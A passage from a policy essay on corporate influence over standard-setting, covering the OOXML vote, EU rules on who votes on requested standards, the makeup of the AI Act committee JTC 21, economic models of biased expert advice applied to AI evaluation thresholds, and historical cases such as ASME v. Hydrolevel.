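The countries had sent in thousands of comments, many of them duplicates. In February 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with about 1,000 proposed changes. They discussed only some of these and voted on most of the rest in bulk. Countries then had 30 days to reconsider their votes. This time 24 of 32 participating members (75 per cent) were in favour, and only ten of 71 countries (14 per cent) were against.

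Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against how ISO and IEC had handled the process. The two organisations' management boards rejected the appeals, and the standard came out in November 2008. Thirteen members of the Norwegian committee resigned because their national body had voted yes against the advice of most of the committee.

ISO's voting rules did some good, because the failed ballot forced Microsoft and Ecma to answer the objections. But the rules did less to ensure that anyone examined the answers. A country whose experts had not had time to read 1,000 changes still had a full vote on them, and a company with a large team was well placed to tell that country's delegates what the changes meant.

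### Regulation (EU) 2022/2480

Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which has applied since 9 July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023), changed who may vote on standards that the European Commission requests in support of EU law or policy. These include harmonised standards, which give companies that follow them a legal presumption of complying with an EU law.

Only the national standards bodies of EEA countries may now take the key decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. CEN's *Voting policy* lists these decisions as accepting or refusing the request, starting the projects needed to fulfil it, and adopting, revising or withdrawing the resulting standards.

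The Commission explained its reasons in its standardisation strategy of February 2022. It particularly criticised ETSI, where it said some multinational companies had acquired more votes than the bodies representing the whole range of interested parties. It also wanted to prevent undue influence from outside the EEA on standards in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and hydrogen. The EU considered national bodies better placed to consider the public interest and smaller organisations.

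CEN and CENELEC responded by counting the votes on requested standards twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the EEA. If the EEA members approve a draft, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If only the full membership approves it, the technical committee and then the governing technical board look for agreement, and if they find none, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. Britain, Turkey and Switzerland still vote, but they can't outvote the EEA members. ETSI used to let companies vote on whether to accept requests for standards, but now only the national bodies decide.

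For AI, the Commission went further and left ETSI out. It sent its May 2023 request for standards under the AI Act only to CEN and CENELEC, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant at ETSI.

The regulation covers the final votes and leaves drafting largely unchanged. An American company can no longer use its 29 votes at ETSI on a requested standard, but its Dublin staff can still help decide how Ireland votes and can sit in the working group that writes the text. The European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can comment on drafts, but the regulation did not give them a vote.

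## What happens when companies know more than the public side

A company can influence a standard long before anyone votes if its employees know more than the other committee members and can spend more time on the work. Companies may have this advantage in JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, but outsiders can't easily tell who its members are.

### Who sits on JTC 21

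CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few from other websites. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society.

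More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Among the multinationals, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, and Amazon had two. The group found at least one Google employee but mentioned nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The full committee is larger than the group Corporate Europe Observatory counted. The European Commission put it at more than 200 experts at the time, and the committee itself reports over 300. If it had 300 members, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 157 of them, more than half. The business share of the full committee could then be anywhere from 26 per cent, if none of the missing members worked in business, to 78 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the count alone is weak evidence of the committee's overall business share.

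The campaign group's count may overstate the consultants' share, because consultants have more to gain than civil servants from mentioning the committee online, where it can win them clients. The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention it. However, the group published its method, and several insiders thought the list looked accurate.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission initially acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later, it cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The results are on an internal platform that outsiders can't use. The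 *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported on the survey but gave no figures.

Both counts could be right, because they may have classified consultants differently. Company employees alone made up 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's list. Adding consultants gives business a majority, while counting them as independents leaves 62 per cent of the list outside business. The Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classified them. The membership may also have changed, or the respondents may not have been typical.

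Figures for some of the national committees that decide countries' votes are more reliable, because the national standards bodies disclose the committees' members. People representing corporate interests made up 56 per cent of the French AI committee, 50 per cent of the British and 58 per cent of the Dutch, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The Dutch committee had more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

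A committee may also have many members but only a few who do the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Three employees of large companies would be a majority of a group of five, however many other members the committee had.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the committee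 would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official statistics on whom the members represented. Its officials could see the membership list, but the list showed only which national body had appointed each expert, so the Commission could not tell from it how many worked for companies the standards would govern.

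The Commission also rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule would shut out every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of knowledge it needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but not against disclosing them, because a Microsoft engineer could name their employer and stay on the committee. Its objections to disclosure were weaker. The Commission said that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests.

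The Commission relied instead on its own checks. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Such a review can catch a weak clause whoever wrote it, if the officials know enough to see that it is weak.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. She credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviewing standards before approving them, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*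 (2026), but encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness. She assessed the Commission's conduct, so her finding doesn't settle whether companies dominate the committee.

### Fees, travel and working hours

Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels on top of the membership fee for a national standards body. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to documents. The fee would be negligible for a multinational company, which may already employ people who have worked on standards for 20 years.

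The time the work takes probably keeps out more people than fees do. ETUC reported that in late 2025 the group drafting the risk management standard was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text. At ten minutes each, those requests would take one person about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks, for this standard alone. Meanwhile, public consultations on three other documents were due to close within three weeks of each other. The committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen that November lasted four days.

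The EU tries to reduce this disadvantage by paying four organisations to take part in standards work. The European Commission gives these yearly averages:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

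The grants cover all standards work, not only AI. If an expert costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people to follow every standard that affects workers. A Commission evaluation found that EU money covers most of the organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with long procedures, the expense of taking part and a lack of standards expertise. The largest grant goes to an organisation that represents businesses, whose interests may differ from those of consumers and workers.

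These organisations can be influential despite their small numbers. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards, which are among the most important for the AI Act. ANEC has experts in every working group. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were helping to secure better protection of fundamental rights. But ECOS, which has a small staff and many other standards to follow, seems mostly to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

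Removing company experts would probably make matters worse. According to ETUC, Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that the committee's long delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee seems to need more people who understand AI and don't work for the companies that develop it.

### The American committee

Companies are also prominent in the committee that prepares the US position on international AI standards. The standards organisation INCITS runs the committee and describes it as the US counterpart to SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the farm machinery maker John Deere and the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente. INCITS's *AI* lists the committee's officers in about 2024, when the chair came from CertientAI,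 the vice-chair from Google, the secretary from Accenture and the international representative from Microsoft.

INCITS names the participating organisations on its website and still attracts large companies. This weakens the case for keeping affiliations secret at JTC 21.

The American list also shows why the share of members from industry can mislead. A hospital group that buys AI systems may want strict tests because it has to deal with the consequences if a system fails. Nvidia, which sells the chips these systems run on, has different reasons to care about a standard. The 54 company representatives counted by Corporate Europe Observatory also came from many industries, including medical devices and telecoms, so they can't all have wanted the same thing.

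But people from different industries can share assumptions that outsiders would question. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory about an international definition of risk that would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The expert said nobody at SC 42 challenged it until members of JTC 21 looked at it with the AI Act in mind.

Companies' experience also helps them write the first draft. The researcher Kris Shrishak said that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and other participants then have to argue for changes.

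### Advice from an interested expert

Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who has something to gain. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Suppose officials have to decide what score on a hacking test should delay a model's release. The right threshold is between 0 and 1, and the officials consider every value in that range equally likely. A developer's engineer knows the right threshold but wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, *b*, because a higher threshold means fewer delays. The engineer can tell the officials anything without penalty, and they can't check it. The officials then choose the threshold. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen threshold and the one it wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

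Exact advice doesn't work here. If *b* is 0.05 and the officials believe whatever they hear, an engineer who knows the right answer is 0.50 will say 0.55. If the officials learn to subtract 0.05, the engineer will add another 0.05. But vague advice can still be honest. If the engineer can only say "low", "medium" or "high", exaggerating may raise the threshold much more than even the engineer wants.

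When the officials hear one of these messages, their best choice is the middle of the range it covers. At a boundary between two ranges, the engineer must be equally happy with either middle. The engineer's preferred threshold is *b* above the boundary, so it must lie halfway between the two middles, which requires the upper range to be 4*b* wider than the lower one.

If there are *N* messages and the lowest range has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. The lowest range needs a positive width, so *N* different messages are possible only if

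2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the engineer can send at most three. "Low" covers thresholds from 0 to 0.13, "medium" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" from 0.47 to 1. The officials respond by choosing 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

The engineer's advice is most precise when it goes against the developer's interest. "Low" narrows the answer to about an eighth of the possible values, while "high" leaves more than half. Officials can therefore expect to learn more from a developer that asks for a strict test than from one that asks for a lenient one.

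The officials' average squared error with *N* messages is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

For *b* = 0.05 and three messages, the officials' average squared error is about 0.016. Without any advice, their best choice would be 0.5, with an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Biased advice therefore helps here, but it leaves out much of what the engineer knows. The formula describes the best case, because the officials might ignore the engineer completely, and then the engineer would have no reason to say anything useful.

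### Letting the expert decide

The officials could instead let the engineer set the threshold. The engineer would set it too high by exactly *b*, so the squared error would be *b*². With *b* = 0.05 this is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error from taking advice. The officials would therefore get a better threshold, by their own standards, if they let the engineer decide.

The comparison changes as the engineer's bias grows:

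| Bias, *b* | Most messages possible | Error with advice | Error if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Once *b* reaches 0.25, the engineer sends the same message whatever the facts are, so the officials learn nothing by asking. Letting the engineer decide is still slightly better than guessing until *b* is about 0.29. At *b* = 0.3, the officials do better to ignore the engineer and choose 0.5 themselves.

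Wouter Dessein extended this comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). He showed that a decision-maker should generally delegate to an expert rather than ask for advice, as long as the expert's bias is small compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who fears a veto will propose something that will avoid one, and the proposal reflects less of what the expert knows.

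This is a serious argument for giving developers a real say, but it has to be applied to each question separately. When testers need to connect a model to a hacking tool, the developer's engineer probably also wants the tool to work, so *b* is close to zero and the testers can safely leave the choice to the engineer. But *b* may be very large when a score could delay a profitable release by a month. A seat on a drafting committee or a board usually covers both kinds of question, so a developer that deserves the final word on the tools may also gain a say over the threshold.

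Officials also don't know how biased a developer is. Suppose *b* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.4. Delegating would then give an average squared error of 0.081, hardly better than the 0.083 from guessing, even though delegation looks sensible at the average bias of 0.225. This is because squaring the error gives the large bias much more weight.

The model may overstate the case for delegation in other ways too. It treats a threshold that is too strict as no worse than one that is too lenient by the same amount. But a threshold that is too lenient could let through an AI model that helps people attack hospitals, and an engineer who wants a higher threshold always errs in that direction. The model also assumes that the engineer knows the right answer, though nobody yet knows exactly which test score makes an AI model dangerous. It covers only one decision, whereas officials who leave every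 threshold to developers may lose the ability to set one themselves. But a developer that expects to work with the same officials for years has a reason to be more honest than the model assumes.

Officials may not learn much more by asking several developers instead of one. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies a decision-maker who consults two equally informed experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction. If Google and OpenAI both want a lenient threshold, officials may learn little more from the two companies than from the less biased one. They would gain more from an expert who wants too strict a threshold. But that expert would have to know as much as the developers, and people outside the companies often lack the time, money and access to learn that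 much.

### When testers can check

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the officials know only what the engineer tells them, whereas testers who can run the AI model themselves have their own evidence. Suppose their tests narrow the right threshold to a range 0.1 wide. If they choose the middle, their average squared error is 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, which is a third of the error from letting an engineer with a bias of 0.05 decide. Better testing therefore weakens the case for delegation, and an evaluation body with little money for testing has more reason to let developers make its decisions.

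A test can also settle a disagreement without anyone having to judge the other side's motives. OpenAI's engineers believed that two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, but CAISI showed they were wrong by building an attack that worked.

A company may disclose even bad results when it can't fake the evidence, for reasons Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate 1981 papers. Suppose several developers can each prove how safe their model is, and officials assume the worst about any that stay silent. The developer with the safest model will publish its evidence. The developer with the next safest will then want to publish too, so that officials don't group it with the rest, and so on until only the least safe model is left.

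Officials can't safely treat a company's silence as a sign of bad news when there may be an innocent reason for it. The UK AISI could not infer much about Mythos 5.1 from the fact that Anthropic had not submitted it, because the White House had reportedly asked American companies to hold models back. Treating silence as a warning also doesn't help when officials can't act on their suspicions, or when the company itself doesn't know about the evidence. Anthropic, for example, found one incident only while preparing records for METR.

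Even testers with good access depend on the developer for help with elicitation. If a model completes a network attack, the developer can't dispute that it is capable of one. But when a model fails, the developer is the most likely to know what would have helped it, and has a reason not to say so. Testers with a copy of the weights need less of this help, so wider access can partly make up for a lack of expertise.

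Standards committees can often test less of what they discuss. If a company claims that a requirement would cost it €10 million a year, the other members can't easily check, because the company keeps its accounts private. Other questions involve the value choices that Hadfield and Clark describe. For example, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, and no experiment can show what that level is. Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had succeeded in "turning a social issue into a technical one".

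## Whether committee outcomes favour established firms

Companies that know more than other committee members do not always get the standard they want. Critics of industry influence often combine three claims about incumbents, the firms already established in a market: that they supply most of the people and documents, that committees adopt more of their proposals, and that the resulting standards are worse for everyone else. There is good evidence of heavy participation, mixed evidence of greater success, and very little evidence of harm.

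### A few firms do most of the work

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for most of the world's mobile networks and keeps unusually full records. Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, collected about 300,000 written contributions and the attendance lists from 825 working group meetings since 2005. They estimated that participants spent 3.45 million hours in these meetings. Of the 492 firms that attended, nine submitted 60 per cent of the contributions and 161 submitted none. Two of the three authors worked for Qualcomm, which takes part in 3GPP, but the records are public.

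More recent figures are similar. According to a PYMNTS column (2024), six companies, about 1 per cent of 3GPP's members, made 54 per cent of the written contributions between 2016 and October 2023. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) reports that 20 of 397 organisations supply half the representatives in the World Wide Web Consortium's official working groups. Excluding invited experts, the four largest contingents come from browser makers.

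Counting documents is a crude way to measure influence. Qualcomm (2022) pointed out that a 3GPP working group often merely "notes" a document whose idea it accepts, and that most late change requests tidy up a specification without adding anything new. Qualcomm has an interest in how people rank contributors, but the records partly support its point. Working groups approved 27 per cent of the contributions that Baron and colleagues collected, noted 21 per cent, and never got to another 15 per cent, usually for lack of time.

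Firms that contribute little may also be content with that. In *Clubs and Standards*, Leiponen (2005) found that only 58 of 3GPP's more than 300 member firms backed a new work item in 2000. Many of the others probably joined to learn what was coming. A company that makes phone components, for example, needs to know which design will win but may not care which.

### Whose proposals succeed

One of the earliest statistical studies of committee decisions, by Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu in 1990, strongly supported the critics. According to Leiponen's summary, a proposal was more likely to win if its sponsors were large and submitted many documents, but its technical superiority made no significant difference.

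Later research found that a firm's size matters less than its connections. Leiponen compared 122 firms in 3GPP, using their characteristics in 2000 to explain their influence over the next two years. Each additional membership of an outside industry association was associated with about 25 per cent more chair and vice-chair posts, other things being equal. Firms with more memberships also had a larger share of their change requests approved. The largest firms did not have a significantly higher success rate than the smallest, but they got more requests approved in total, mainly because they submitted more.

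Outside associations let a few firms agree on a proposal before the formal committee sees it. By the time other members can comment, the work may be too far advanced to reopen. Taking part in a single association can cost millions of dollars a year in fees, travel and staff, and Motorola belonged to at least 35 wireless industry organisations in 2002. A rule about who sits on the official committee would not affect agreements firms had already made elsewhere.

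Causation could also run the other way, since associations may want influential firms as members. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, addressed this by following firms over time and treating a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms as natural experiments. Both events changed firms' connections for reasons largely outside any one firm's control. The results supported the view that connections made in consortia help firms shape new specifications.

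Some of these connections belong to individuals, who can take them to a new employer. *Social Capital for Hire?* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) studied American wireless standards committees from 1991 to 2000. It used attendance lists from 936 meetings to calculate how often each firm's engineers met those of other firms, and identified 301 moves by engineers between member firms. It measured a firm's influence by the number of committee projects that included its patents and the number that its employees edited.

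Firms that hired well-connected engineers became better connected, and better-connected firms had more influence. On a scale where the best-connected firm scores 100, ten extra points were associated with roughly 35 per cent more projects containing the firm's patents and 80 per cent more projects edited by its staff. Firm size did not help on either measure, while holding many patents helped on one.

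This is good evidence that relationships matter, but it doesn't fully separate their effect from that of a firm's plans. A company expanding its wireless business may both hire experienced engineers and submit better proposals.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) gives another reason why large firms sometimes lose. They surveyed American and European companies about international standards and found that American firms had less influence over product standards than the size of their economy would suggest. In each European country, a single national body usually told firms about international drafts early and presented an agreed position. The American system was split among hundreds of competing organisations, so its firms often heard about a draft too late to change it. The survey relied on companies' own accounts of their influence, which may be inaccurate. But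 if the explanation is right, a smaller firm can do better than a larger one by hearing about a draft earlier.

### When the winner has the better technology

A firm may win many committee decisions because it makes good proposals. Researchers can count approvals, but it is much harder to judge which proposal deserved to win. Dokko and Rosenkopf note that often no option is best on every measure. One radio design might carry more calls while another costs less to install, and choosing either would not be an obvious mistake.

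Patents are just as hard to interpret. A firm with many relevant patents may have invented the best technology, or it may be able to block or charge anyone who chooses a different one. Either explanation would produce the same correlation between patents and success in committee.

Newcomers with good technology can win, as Qualcomm did early in its history. In the late 1980s it developed CDMA, a way for many phone calls to share the same radio frequencies. Ericsson, Nokia and Motorola, the industry's leaders, supported a rival method, but CDMA used the available frequencies more efficiently, and the American committee adopted it as a standard in 1993. Nokia and Ericsson later promoted their own version of CDMA for the next generation of networks.

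The committee's decision also made Qualcomm very powerful. Handset makers have since paid it billions of dollars in royalties, according to Dokko and Rosenkopf. The open committee had let Qualcomm in as a newcomer, and the company then became an incumbent with a strong interest in later committees' decisions.

### How commercial interests slow a committee

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) measures a harm from commercial participation that does not depend on who wins. It covers 2,601 proposals made between 1993 and 2003 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic standards. During that period, the task force changed from a largely academic group into one where companies had a great deal of money at stake.

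For each working group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on the group's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses. Simcoe then tested whether a higher commercial share slowed standards more than it slowed documents that the task force publishes without endorsing as standards. These documents go through the same process but give companies much less to fight over. The comparison helps separate the effect of commercial participation from the difficulty of the subject, because companies may be attracted to difficult subjects that would take a long time anyway.

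Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months for standards that took 774 days on average. In other versions of the analysis, the effect ranged from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point, or from five months to a year in total. The delays were longest for standards close to the applications that companies were selling, and much shorter for the older, deeper layers of the network.

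Standards proposed by academic and non-profit authors took about five months longer still, relative to their other documents. Simcoe attributes this to their having less to trade. A company can offer a cheap patent licence or support a rival's proposal in another group, but a university researcher who cares about one standard usually can't. The extra delay is less certain, because it shrinks to about three months and is no longer statistically significant in comparisons within the same working group.

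### Whether anyone else is worse off

In Simcoe's model, delay can be worthwhile because the technology improves while members argue, and a committee that is hard to satisfy may end up with a better standard. Delay becomes wasteful when members gain privately from having their own design chosen and can't easily compensate the losers. Simcoe doesn't estimate what users gained or lost.

Harm to competitors is easier to find. Leiponen describes earlier research on GSM, the European mobile phone standard. It found that Motorola used its patents and its alliances with European manufacturers to essentially keep Japanese suppliers out of the European market in the early 1990s. But GSM also became the most widely used mobile system of its generation, and customers could use their phones in many countries, so the standard was probably good for most people who bought a phone.

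Incumbents tried hard to control the result in both the vote on plastic conduit and the contest over Microsoft's document format, and the steel companies succeeded for a few years in the conduit case. Cases like these reach courts and newspapers because something went wrong, so they can't show how often it does. Measuring the harm properly would require knowing what standard the committee would have written without the incumbents, and nobody has a convincing way to find that out.

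### The letter about Hydrolevel's fuel cutoff

The closest precedent for a company helping to judge the safety of a competitor's product is *ASME v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code, which 46 states had adopted by then. The code requires heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

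McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A small company, Hydrolevel, then introduced one that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that moving water would not trigger it falsely. In 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, a gas company in Brooklyn.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. They planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin both helped draft the letter, which didn't mention Hydrolevel.

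ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee. The rules let him answer it as an unofficial communication, without consulting the other members. He wrote that a time delay would give no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level, and ASME sent his answer on its own letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used his answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

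Hydrolevel learned of ASME's letter from a former customer and complained. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. He stayed out of its discussion of the complaint but helped write a crucial sentence of the reply. ASME stood by its first letter but added that a device with a delay could comply if the boiler maker positioned it to cut off the fuel in time. James's part in writing the original question became public only after a newspaper investigation and a Senate hearing.

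Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.3 million before the usual tripling, though an appeals court ordered a new calculation. McDonnell & Miller's owner and the insurer had settled, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether ASME was liable. It ruled six to three that ASME was liable, even if nobody else there had known of or approved the plan. The majority reasoned that ASME had let the two men speak with its authority and was in the best position to prevent them from abusing it. The dissenters objected to punishing a non-profit body for volunteers' acts that had not benefited it.

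An independent engineer might also have raised the technical worry about the delay, which made the abuse harder to spot. Two people in the right positions only had to answer a routine question, without the subcommittee adopting a bad rule or holding a rigged vote. Customers who read the reply had no way of knowing that a competitor had helped to write both the question and the answer.

### What JTC 21's texts show

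Nobody has studied the results of AI standards committees in this way yet, and JTC 21 would be a difficult place to start because its working drafts and members' comments are confidential. The public can comment on a draft once it is nearly finished, but by then the text no longer shows who proposed each clause or what the committee rejected.

The clearest evidence is the dispute over quality management, in which large technology companies wanted to reuse an international standard. ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

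JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, which went out for public comment in October 2025. The companies probably still influenced it a good deal through the parts of the international text that the committee kept, but they did not get that text adopted in full.

This is only one decision, and it could understate companies' influence, because people outside the committee knew about the dispute and the European Commission had taken a side. A company might have much more success with a dull clause about how many tests to run or how long to keep the results. Standards can also leave the most important choice to the company. For example, the main international standard on the risks of medical devices requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. An AI standard written the same way could look demanding and still let a developer choose a lenient limit.

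### Successive drafts of the EU code of practice

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better documented, because the AI Office published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version in July 2025. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part.

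Model providers also had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. The Commission explained that the code was mainly addressed to providers, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl objected that everyone else had mostly been limited to online meetings, where they could post and upvote questions.

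Some later changes suited the industry. The second draft of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider. Technology companies had complained that the code went beyond the AI Act, and campaigners saw the change as a concession to the companies.

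After the industry complained, the drafters removed discrimination from the code's list of risks that developers must always assess, but the timing doesn't show that the complaints caused the change. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. The drafters could have made the change for that reason without hearing from any company. The American government was also pressing the EU to go easier on technology companies in early 2025. The final code partly reversed the change. It kept discrimination off the list but required developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

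The rules on outside testing are a better guide to how much the companies could achieve, because the companies made specific objections to them. The third draft required developers to get an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before release, unless the model was similar to one already shown to be safe. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, called these assessments burdensome.

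The final code still requires independent outside evaluators, but the rule became easier to satisfy. Outsiders now have to evaluate the model, a narrower task than assessing all its systemic risks, and a developer is exempt if it has searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The exemption may be a concession to the industry or a sensible response to a shortage of evaluators.

Developers also disagreed about the resulting code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went far beyond the AI Act. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the industry did not write the code, though a company can also criticise a text it has already weakened.

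A drafter's account of why they made a change would be stronger evidence that lobbying caused it, as would wording that matches a company's proposal and that nobody else had suggested. Researchers would also need to know which requests the drafters refused. If the drafters accepted three in ten requests from companies and three in ten from campaigners, the workshops may have given the companies little advantage. Only some participants published their comments on the drafts, so outsiders can't yet compare these rates.

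### Boilers that stopped exploding and brakes that failed

The boiler code at the centre of the Hydrolevel case is also one of the best examples of industry engineers making people safer. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state introduced safety rules, and other places wrote different ones, so a boiler legal in one state could be illegal in the next. ASME set up a committee that included boiler makers, a steel maker, an insurance engineer and professors, and it completed a common code in 1914.

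Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even as boilers ran at higher pressures. Steel, welding and inspection also improved, so the code was not the only cause. But the committee clearly wrote rules that worked, even with manufacturers on it. Manufacturers had reasons to want good rules, since explosions frightened customers and a common code let them sell the same boiler everywhere. Insurers wanted strict rules because they paid for the damage.

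An American rule on truck brakes shows what can happen when regulators require more than manufacturers can reliably build. In the early 1970s the road safety agency set stopping distances that, in practice, forced makers of heavy trucks to fit anti-lock brakes from 1975. Manufacturers and truck operators had warned that the brakes weren't reliable enough, and some did fail on the road. In 1978 a federal appeals court suspended the main requirements because the agency had not shown that they were reasonable and practicable when they took effect.

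The agency had heard the industry's warnings but needed to do more testing of its own to tell whether they were sound. Anti-lock brakes later became reliable, and the agency successfully required them on new heavy trucks in the 1990s.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The findings about participation probably apply to AI testing with little change, because frontier developers have the same advantage in staff and money. The findings about personal connections should also apply, since evaluation bodies recruit from the companies they test.

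Evidence about whose proposals win is less useful, because most of it comes from compatibility standards, which let products from different companies work together. When a committee chooses between two radio designs, one company's gain is often another's loss, so rivals check each other's claims. On a safety threshold, rivals may all want the same thing. If a strict limit on a model's hacking ability would reduce every developer's sales, a committee of developers could agree on a lenient one quickly and without conflict. The delays Simcoe studied come from conflict between members, so quick, friendly agreement may be a worse sign in AI safety than in internet standards.

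Developers won't always be united, however. One with excellent safeguards might want a strict safeguards test that its competitors would fail. Large developers might also welcome an expensive test. A $5 million evaluation would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. Established companies could therefore support strict rules for reasons that have little to do with safety, though the rules might still make the public safer.

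Compatibility standards also face a check that safety thresholds lack. Customers and manufacturers can refuse to adopt a committee's poor design for connecting phones, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack had no say in which AI model the attacker used or how strictly anyone tested it. Boiler makers negotiated with insurers, who would pay for the accidents a lenient rule allowed, while AI developers do not yet face an equally powerful counterpart.

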